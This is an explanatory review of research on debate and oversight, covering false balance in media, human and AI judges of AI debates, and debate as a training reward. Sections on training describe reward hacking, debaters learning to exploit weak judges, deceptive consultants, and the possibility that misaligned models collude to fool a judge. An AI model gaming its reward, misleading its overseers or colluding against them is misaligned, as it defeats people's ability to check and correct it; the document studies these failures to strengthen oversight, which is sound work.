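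The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For instance, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. Participants then answered questions such as how likely two economists picked at random from the panel were to share an opinion. The correct answer can be calculated from the panel's responses. It is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, for the carbon tax, and about 35% for a statement about the minimum wage, on which the panel split 38%, 27% and 36%.

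Participants who read the two comments saw less difference between the settled and disputed questions, mainly because they underestimated agreement on the settled ones. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on those questions to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments had no detectable effect on perceived agreement.

Koehler found the same pattern with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated the film's overall score. Those who also read an excerpt from the best and the worst review were less able to tell the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones. The effect was modest in two of the experiments, at about 0.3 standard deviations, but was about 0.6 in a third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip it. In that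 experiment, the average estimate for the acclaimed films was 84 out of 100 with the excerpts and 89 without them.

People may have trouble discounting a comment even when they know that someone chose it because it was unusual. Two opposing comments could also lead them to picture two equal camps, or make the whole subject feel uncertain. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. They also used brief comments on subjects that few people feel strongly about, and participants judged what experts thought rather than what was true. But a council member who can't assess the seismology of a power plant has to rely on what seismologists think, so a mistaken impression of their views can easily lead to a mistaken judgment about the plant. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes a later study in which false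 balance could also lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus.

### Whether to answer a science denier

If a broadcaster has already invited someone who rejects well-established science, a scientist must decide whether to appear too. Going might make the denier look like a serious rival, but staying away would leave the false claims unanswered. In 2019, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments on this choice, with 1,773 participants. Five were about vaccination against an invented disease and one was about climate change.

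Participants read or heard a denier's argument, such as the claim that nobody should accept a vaccine until it is 100% safe. One group got no reply from a scientist. A second got a reply about the facts, such as the vaccine's safety record. A third got a reply about the denier's technique, here the demand for a certainty that no medical product can offer. A fourth got both kinds of reply.

Compared with leaving the denier unanswered, either kind of reply reduced the damage to people's attitudes and intentions by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Using both kinds was not detectably better than using one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replies backfired. People who distrusted vaccines, and so were more easily swayed by the denier, seemed to benefit most from the replies.

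But a reply usually didn't undo all the harm. In the five experiments on vaccination, participants were usually less willing to get vaccinated after the discussion than before it, even if a scientist had taken part. In the climate experiment, the denier worsened people's attitudes to acting on climate change but had no detectable effect on their willingness to act. The researchers therefore advise scientists to take part if the discussion would go ahead without them, and to refuse if that would cancel it.

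In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) then tried changing the format. In three laboratory experiments, 887 people, mostly students, watched a mock television discussion about the invented disease. Some saw three scientists facing three deniers, and others saw five scientists facing one. The researchers found no reliable benefit from outnumbering the denier, even when all five scientists spoke. In the last two experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance, which didn't say whether the discussion would have that problem. Reading the explanation reduced the denier's effect on people's willingness to get vaccinated and confidence in the vaccine, whether or not a scientist replied. The benefit was small, and for general attitudes to vaccination it was clear in only one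 of the two experiments.

Koehler's participants saw exact percentages, and the viewers in this experiment saw five people against one, but the distortion still occurred in both cases. A designer planning a debate on a lopsided question should therefore do more than show the numbers. The designer should first decide whether to hold the debate at all. If it goes ahead, explaining the problem beforehand and making sure that someone answers the weaker side both help.

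Whether a debate helps listeners depends on what they already believe. It can help those who start out unsure. But if they are already 90% sure of a true claim because they trust the experts, and a debate lowers their confidence to 80%, their Brier score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04. Experimenters who test debate tools usually pick questions that observers find hard, so they would miss this kind of harm. They could detect it by including some questions that most observers get right without help.

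Mill would object to leaving settled questions out of public debate, because people have often been sure of things that turned out to be false. Warning an audience about false balance carries a milder form of the same risk, since it could lead them to dismiss a dissenter who is right. Schmid and colleagues couldn't measure that risk, because the dissenters in their experiments were always wrong. To find out whether warnings make listeners more accurate or just more deferential, researchers would also have to test them on disputes where the lone dissenter was correct.

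## Human judges of AI debates

Suppose a safety regulator asks an AI model whether a crack in a reactor's cooling pipe is dangerous, and the model is far better at metallurgy than anyone at the agency. The regulator can't check the answer directly but still has to decide whether to shut the reactor down. Research on scalable oversight starts from this problem. If a second model argues for the opposite answer, the regulator may be able to work out which answer is right without learning metallurgy.

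Agreement between the two models wouldn't help the judge much, because they are usually copies of the same model and make many of the same mistakes. A developer who suspects a model of lying likewise learns little when a second copy gives the same answer. In most experiments the researchers also tell each debater which answer to defend, so a debater that conceded would leave the judge with only one side of the case. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues told each copy to argue consistently for its own side to the end. Their model had been trained to be truthful, and they worried that its two copies would drift towards a shared position and merely word it differently. Debaters instructed this way are not meant to agree, and their debate is useful only if the judge ends up with the right answer.

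### What the hidden stories contributed

In one of the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether short debates helped judges answer difficult reading-comprehension questions without full access to the information. According to Carro and colleagues, the debates did not make judges more accurate.

Two later experiments used questions from the same collection but let the debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. The debaters could back up their claims with quotations that software checked against the text. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people wrote most of the speeches, though some debaters were AIs. Khan and colleagues used only AI debaters in 2024. Both experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

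| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging human debaters | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging AI debaters | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI models judging AI debaters | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An invented example shows why a text hidden from the judge suits debate. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain sabotaged the engine. One debater quotes a line in which the captain stands alone beside the engine with a wrench. The other quotes a line from the next page, in which the engineer thanks the captain for fixing it. The judge only has to compare the two lines. A dishonest consultant would have shown the judge the first line and revealed the second only if the judge asked the right question. Software checks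 the quotations, so neither debater can invent a line.

In the 2023 experiment, human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived human judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if half of the consultants were defending wrong answers, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. An opponent mainly protects the judge when the consultant is defending a wrong answer.

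The second row of the table is an exception, where Michael and colleagues detected no difference between AI debate and AI consultancy. This was partly because their AI debaters were poor at using the story. Relative to the length of their speeches, they quoted less than half as much of it as human debaters did. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy look safer. These were 2023 models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would lie, but it does suggest that debate helps when the debaters bring the judge new evidence.

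Judges also became more accurate when Khan and colleagues optimised the debaters to persuade them. In consultancy, however, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes, as Recchia and colleagues note in their review of the experiment. A persuasive adviser can mislead a judge when nobody argues the other side, but in a debate the honest side becomes more persuasive too.

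Some judges were far better than others. The two best judges in the 2023 experiment, both researchers on the project, correctly decided all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. A judge with the average accuracy of 84% would do this about once in 500 attempts. The better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Choosing or training judges well might therefore matter as much as having a debate, though the two best judges helped design the experiment and so were not typical users.

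When judges were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right only 88% of the time. Some of that shortfall comes from doubtful official answers.

When a story is hidden from the judge, their ignorance is easy to fix, because they would understand the evidence if they saw it. A council member with a 2,000-page safety report is in a similar position. The regulator with the cracked pipe isn't, because they might not understand a quotation from a metallurgy journal. Carro and colleagues summarise later work as showing that, when no information is hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat letting them answer directly. The experiments with stories are good evidence that debate can help people find relevant facts, but weaker evidence that it can help them follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

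### Judges with opinions about COVID-19 and the climate

Rahman and colleagues tested AI debate on subjects that people have strong views about, unlike the details of a fictional story. The judges held mainstream or sceptical beliefs, and the debates covered claims about climate change as well as the COVID-19 claims.

Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects, with the largest advantage on COVID-19, where its lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics. These figures compare the final accuracy of judges who had a debate with that of judges who had a consultant, and don't measure how much either group improved. They probably overstate debate's advantage slightly, because its group was slightly more accurate to begin with.

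Mainstream judges seem to have gained more from debate because they did worse with a lone adviser. In consultancy, their odds of a correct verdict were 0.7 times those of the sceptics. If the sceptics were right 63% of the time, for example, that ratio would put the mainstream judges at about 54%. After a debate the ratio was 1.1, so the two groups did about equally well. Perhaps people with mainstream views are more willing to trust an adviser who sounds like an expert, even when the adviser is wrong. But with only 34 people in each group, the change in the ratio could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The experiment shows that debate can help people who already have opinions, but it doesn't establish whether debate helps one group more than the other.

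The advisers also did not win mainly by charm. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the methods of persuasion in each session. Debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, and consultants on between 43% and 56%, depending on the judge's beliefs and whether the consultant was right. Advisers rarely appealed to empathy, told personal stories or tried to build rapport. This is encouraging, although a consultant has no opponent and so has fewer statements to contradict.

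The researchers also replaced the human judges with AI models. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a set of personas that matched the human judges' age, gender, education, politics, type of home area and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate on COVID-19 claims, the judges' accuracy was:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
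| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Surprisingly, the AI judges given personas were more accurate in this experiment than the people they were modelled on, but they weren't close imitations. After a debate, they gave the same verdict as their human counterparts on 66.1% of claims, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona (67.9%). The humans were right 70.1% of the time and the persona judges 78.5%, and two judges with those accuracies would agree on about 61% of two-way choices even if their mistakes were unrelated. Researchers therefore can't use a persona judge to predict how a sceptical person would react to a debate.

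Debaters who knew the persona could have told the judge what someone with those beliefs wants to hear. Accuracy was no lower when they had this information, but nobody had trained them to win. A debater with a strong incentive to win might make more use of what it knew about the judge.

### One debate for each judge

Carro and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each, so a judge read no more than 600 words. The debaters' advantage was that they generally knew more than the judges,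 not that they had access to a hidden text. The judges were English speakers recruited through Prolific.

About half of the judges in each group started with a mistaken general belief about their topic, so a group that ignored the debate and relied on those beliefs would score about 50%. If 80% of the judges had started with the correct belief, the group could have scored about 80% without learning anything, and a debate that merely confused people would have looked harmful. The balance also lets the researchers see whether a debate corrects people who are wrong without misleading those who are right.

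In the main comparison, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the small fall in consultancy, from 51.25% to 48.75%, could have been chance. This shows that the debate group improved, but not that it ended up better than random guessing.

The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right at the end. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that judges who read a debate do better than chance.

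Two other groups strengthen the case for debate. Both first did the same task as the 92, reading the same kind of debate and giving a verdict on the same claim. One group then discussed the claim with other people, and the other discussed it with AI models.

| Group | People (implied by the percentages) | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
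| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Overall, the share of correct verdicts among the 324 people who read a debate rose from 48% to 59%. Random guessing would produce a final score at least that high only about once in a thousand tries. This rough calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because it treats the verdicts as independent although many were about the same ten topics. Still, the results suggest that the debates helped, and that the improvement was nearer to 10 points than 16. About four in ten judges were still wrong after reading a debate, which would be a poor record in safety-critical supervision.

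#### Related questions

A good debate might also help a judge answer questions that the debaters never discussed. To test this, Carro and colleagues asked another group a different question from the one debated. For example, a judge might read a debate about 1970s American policy on supersonic airliners, then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned from the debate that such airliners carried passengers would have a good clue.

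This group was right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, but the final figure was not significantly better than chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). The researchers argue that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the group that answered the question it had heard debated. But the interval for the difference between the groups ran from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with the benefit carrying over completely or not at all.

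The design also made transfer easier than it would usually be, because each false statement followed from one general falsehood and the debaters were told to keep their arguments consistent with it. The claims in a real controversy are rarely so closely connected. For example, learning that a plant's backup generators are sound tells a council member nothing about its cooling pipes.

#### Which verdicts to trust

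Judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Across the main debate group and the group that went on to talk with other people, 61.3% of judges were right after the debate. Accuracy was 74% among judges with a confidence of at least 75, and 75% among the 27.6% of judges with a confidence of at least 85. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, but the judges with a confidence of at least 85 were still overconfident by at least 10 points on average.

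Judges who were unsure before the debate appeared to benefit more, by about 4 points, but this difference could have been due to chance. It would make sense if firm opinions, right or wrong, are harder to change.

### AI judges in the same experiment

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models that were weaker than the debaters. These are some of the results for models that judged without any instruction about what to believe:

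| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of the changes in the table, only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the large drop for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 84.4% to 76.6%.

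Most of these models already knew the answers, while the human judges started near 50% accuracy. A judge who is right 92% of the time can gain at most 8 percentage points from a debate, but can lose many more if a skilled debater persuades it to abandon correct answers. The experiment therefore tested mainly whether people could learn from a debate and whether the larger AI models could resist being misled. Because these are different tests, the two results conflict less than the paper's title suggests.

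To make the AI judges more like people with prior beliefs, the researchers told half of them to hold the correct general belief and the other half to hold the mistaken one. As intended, this lowered average accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but left Claude Sonnet 4's roughly unchanged (52.3% before and 50.8% after). Among judges told to hold the mistaken belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

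When a researcher gives a model a mistaken belief through its instructions, the effect of a debate on that belief is hard to interpret. A model that gives up the belief has learned something, as a person would have, but it has also stopped following an instruction. A model that keeps the belief may only be following the instruction. Differences between models could therefore reflect how strictly they follow instructions as well as how well they weigh arguments.

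### Panels of judges

A debater might win by exploiting a judge's errors rather than by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. Some theorists have proposed juries as a defence, reasoning that a trick that fools one judge may not fool another. Carro and colleagues looked at several ways of combining judges.

The best results came from weighted voting, in which each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence. If two judges choose answer A with confidence of 40 and 45 and a third chooses B with 90, B wins by 90 to 85. Weighted panels of people were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, while panels using ordinary majority voting improved from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers formed these panels afterwards from verdicts that individual judges had already given, and the percentages imply 72 panels of about three people each.

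Much of the improvement follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. Suppose three judges vote independently and each has a 61% chance of being right. All three are right 23% of the time and exactly two are right 43% of the time, so the majority is right about 66% of the time. If each has only a 47% chance, the majority is right about 46% of the time. Voting therefore helps when individual judges are right more than half the time and hurts when they are right less than half the time. The debate raised the average judge's accuracy from slightly below half to above it, so the panels' accuracy rose by more than the average judge's.

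The same arithmetic makes a panel worse than a single judge when a debater has found a trick that works on most people. If each judge has a 40% chance of seeing through it, a panel of three has a 35% chance and a very large panel almost none. A panel protects against judge hacking only if its members have different weaknesses. The experiment couldn't test that protection properly, because nobody had trained the debaters to look for the judges' weaknesses.

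Discussion didn't help the human judges. After reading the debate, groups of two to four people discussed the claim for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Buenos Aires experiment, a minute of discussion had made people much better at estimating quantities. Each person there knew different things, whereas these judges had all just read the same 600 words on a subject that was new to most of them, so they had little to add.

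Requiring AI panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Each panel in this part of the experiment had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, of which either one or two started with a correct belief and the rest with a mistaken one. The drop came from panels that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels that simply voted did significantly better, but scoring by agreement would have given the consensus panels a perfect score.

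The damage can happen when judges are more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help the panels of copies. The researchers suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive among the copies, or that copies with mistaken beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly. Adding judges did much less than mixing them, and going from three to seven made no significant difference under any of the rules tested.

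### Judges who expect the AI to be right

In the experiments so far, an adviser assigned at random was wrong half the time, so judges had no reason to trust it. A person supervising a real AI system usually knows its answer and knows that the system is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know how well people judge under those conditions, where two biases could mislead them. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

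Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which had found that people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. That looked like successful oversight, with people catching the model's mistakes by questioning it. In the reanalysis, however, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer questions of factual knowledge correctly. Longer conversations may partly reflect harder questions, but the pattern is not what one would expect if questioning the model helped people catch its mistakes.

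They suggest a simpler explanation, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a person knows 30% of the answers and is equally likely to know one whether the model gets it right or wrong. The person will be right on that 30% and on 70% of the rest, for a total of 79%. The person beats the model by 9 points without being able to judge its arguments. If the model improves to 97%, the same person scores 97.9%, an advantage of only 0.9 points. The method therefore stops working as models become more accurate, which is when supervisors need it most.

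In their first study, 192 people questioned a 2023 version of GPT-4 on subjects that non-specialists find hard, so participants could seldom rely on their own knowledge. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple version of debate without replies. The researchers hoped this would make them consider that the model might be wrong.

Reading both arguments made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, but it did improve accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong. The two findings are compatible because the wrong answers were a minority:

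overall accuracy = 0.75 × (accuracy when the AI is right) + 0.25 × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

If a model is right 75% of the time, and people catch 12 points more of its mistakes but reject 4 points more of its correct answers, the two effects cancel. If the model is right 95% of the time, people would need to gain 19 points on its mistakes to make up for each point they lost on its correct answers. An overseer might accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed errors if a missed error could destroy a reactor and a false alarm only wasted an afternoon. Overall accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it can hide the main benefit of hearing the other side.

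In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and checked them by searching the web. One group also received step-by-step advice from the model on how to verify its claims. The advice gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

That extra confidence may not reflect any learning. Suppose the model is right on three-quarters of the questions and people start 70% confident in every answer. If an hour of searching raises their confidence to 80% on right and wrong answers alike, their average Brier score is 0.19 both before and after. People who look for support for an answer can usually find some, and advice from the model that wrote the answer may steer them towards that support.

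These tests were not full debates, since nobody argued back when a participant settled on the wrong answer, but they strengthen the case for hiding from a judge which answer the model would choose. If the regulator with the cracked pipe has already read the model's report, the debaters have to overcome that first impression as well as explain the metallurgy.

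## AI models as judges, and debate as a training signal

The regulator with the cracked pipe needs one good verdict, but the company that built the model can also use verdicts to train it. Irving and colleagues designed their debate game for this purpose. After each ruling, the training program adjusts the model to make speeches like the winner's more likely.

Training takes a huge number of rulings. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that people can't supply them fast enough when one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on an AI judge's scores. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of AI models to judge the training of the next, so the judge will often be weaker than the debaters.

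### How a small error grows in training

A judge's mistake produces one wrong verdict when experimenters are only measuring the judge, but when they use the verdict as the reward, the mistake also trains the model to repeat whatever caused it.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to mathematics problems. Sixty are correct, 38 contain ordinary mistakes, and two contain a rare flaw that the judge never detects. The judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions, 10% of those with ordinary mistakes, and both of those with the rare flaw, so it is right 88% of the time. Each round of training then makes each kind of solution more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

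| Rounds of training | Correct solutions | Solutions the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% | 86% |
| 33 | 48% | 95% | 43% |

The ordinary mistakes disappear almost immediately, and the model improves. But the judge accepts the rare flaw slightly more often than it accepts correct work, and this difference compounds until flawed solutions outnumber correct ones. The judge's accuracy falls sharply even though the judge hasn't changed, because most solutions now contain the one flaw it always misses.

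Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. A developer who watched only the judge's scores would see steady progress. A developer who also had the correct answers would stop at round 3, but could train on those answers directly and wouldn't need a judge.

### Weak judges and self-play in 2024

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weak AI models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though the researchers suggested that models trained to answer questions may be badly prepared for judging debates. Carro and colleagues reported that when no evidence was hidden, debate could make a judge less accurate than answering alone if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. A much weaker judge may not follow the arguments, and an identical one has little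 to learn from them.

Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters to win, using questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. An earlier attempt in 2023 had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. The debater was a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. At first the judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers trained it on human judges' verdicts from earlier experiments.

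The debater then learned by self-play, arguing against copies of itself. At each of its turns, it wrote two alternative speeches. The program continued the debate from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in the debater's side. Training then made the debater more likely to give the speech that led to higher confidence. This process never used the correct answers.

The final version won 67% of its debates against other versions, compared with 31% for the version before self-play. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the final version's debates. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, convincing the judge about half the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

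After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the speeches on a second judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Versions of the debater that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. This was a mild test, though, with a small model and only two rounds of self-play training.

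### A critic for a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues asked when debate makes a weak judge's verdicts accurate enough to train on, though they did no training themselves. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree, so neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Both then argue for two more rounds, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct.

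The researchers compared full debate with three simpler formats. In the first, the judge saw only the solution. In the second, open consultancy, it also read the proposer's further defence of the solution. In the third, it read the solution and the critic's opening statement, but no rebuttals.

The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. A June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5 or less.

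| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
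| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. It did not clearly do so with the smaller Qwen pair on code or mathematics, or with the gpt-oss pair on code. The best result is striking because the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while the debaters could solve 62.5%.

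Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 experiment with hidden stories, worried in a comment that macro-F1 favoured debate simply because its judges agreed less often. Elasky and colleagues replied that this difference would explain only about one point of the 14-point gap for the larger Qwen pair on code. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful rows, by about 11 points on logic, 8 on code and 2.5 to 5 on mathematics. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 gain on code halved to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

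Debate looks weaker when compared with showing the judge only the solution. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.750 with the solution alone. Consultancy had lowered this judge's score, apparently because a longer one-sided defence led it to accept more wrong answers, and debate only brought the score back to about the solution-only level. Debate beat the solution alone by more than about one point in only four of the eight rows.

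### When the critic is a better judge than the judge

In the original experiments on code and logic, debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Every debater, including those in the failing pairs, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough to make debate help.

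The reason is partly arithmetic. If the judge and the critic are each right 75% of the time, and the judge settles disagreements at random, it will still be right 75% of the time. To do better, it has to work out which of them is right on a particular problem.

Elasky and colleagues therefore also reviewed whether judges worked through the problem for themselves. In the successful pairs, judges did so in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. In the failing pairs, they did so less often once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and it mostly summarised the two sides instead. Both faults occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more.

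Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic, and their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain some of that drop. But a judge that mostly copies the critic, like the judge in OpenTrust, is only as reliable as the critic.

Copying was fairly safe here because nobody had trained the critics to win, and they were free to agree. Michael also objected that this makes the set-up a grading aid rather than the adversarial debate researchers need to test.

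Rebuttals made little difference in the successful pairs, where the judge gave the same verdict with or without them on 94% to 99% of problems. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found their judge as accurate after one round of speeches as after two. In Irving and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the debaters need many turns to narrow a large dispute to one checkable point. A developer who only wants to label answers could save money by using a single critique, but rebuttals might still be useful in training, where they affect what the models learn.

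### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, tested debate in training in the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solves a problem. In the baseline, the judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a critique before the judge rules.

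The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never update. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The judge rules eight times on each solution, and apart from penalties for format and length,

Alice's reward = votes for Alice ÷ 8

Bob's reward = 1 − Alice's reward

If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version, which trained on them directly to give an approximate upper bound on performance.

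| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling (2.1 points out of 4.7). That gain is small, and it comes from only three baseline runs and four debate runs. Without a critic, the judge's scores for Alice kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall, as in the invented example above. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak through many more training steps, and the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to the correct answers for much longer. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who doesn't have those answers can't tell when to stop training.

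Kenton and colleagues also tried helping the judge by showing it two solutions to compare, and by making Alice set out her work in short numbered steps. Both led to worse reward hacking than the baseline. The result for numbered steps suggests that an orderly layout doesn't necessarily make errors easier to spot. Critics that didn't train alongside Alice didn't help either.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which sped up reward hacking. A critique slowed the hacking, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further, so that her accuracy nearly matched what she had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals had not helped with the stronger judge. They may therefore matter most when the judge can't work out the answer alone, which could be why they added nothing for the judges who checked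 solutions themselves.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Training also overrode Bob's instruction to confirm correct solutions. He received more reward whenever Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded.

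Trained debaters have also learned to exploit their judges, both in this experiment and in one by Wells and colleagues the same year. To reduce this, Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, Alice's accuracy collapsed. But the limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle flaw.

A critic who knows the right answer may still fail to convey it to the judge. Bob learned reasonably well when the researchers trained him to label Alice's solutions as right or wrong, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

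Unlike an argument map for a council member, this use of debate is meant to train a model. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts, and they accept that he may lie, provided that Alice learns to write solutions that survive his attacks. Nobody has to learn from the transcript, so a format could succeed in training and still be a poor guide for readers. The training also works only if both sides try to win, and models that were already misaligned could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

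### Juries as a defence

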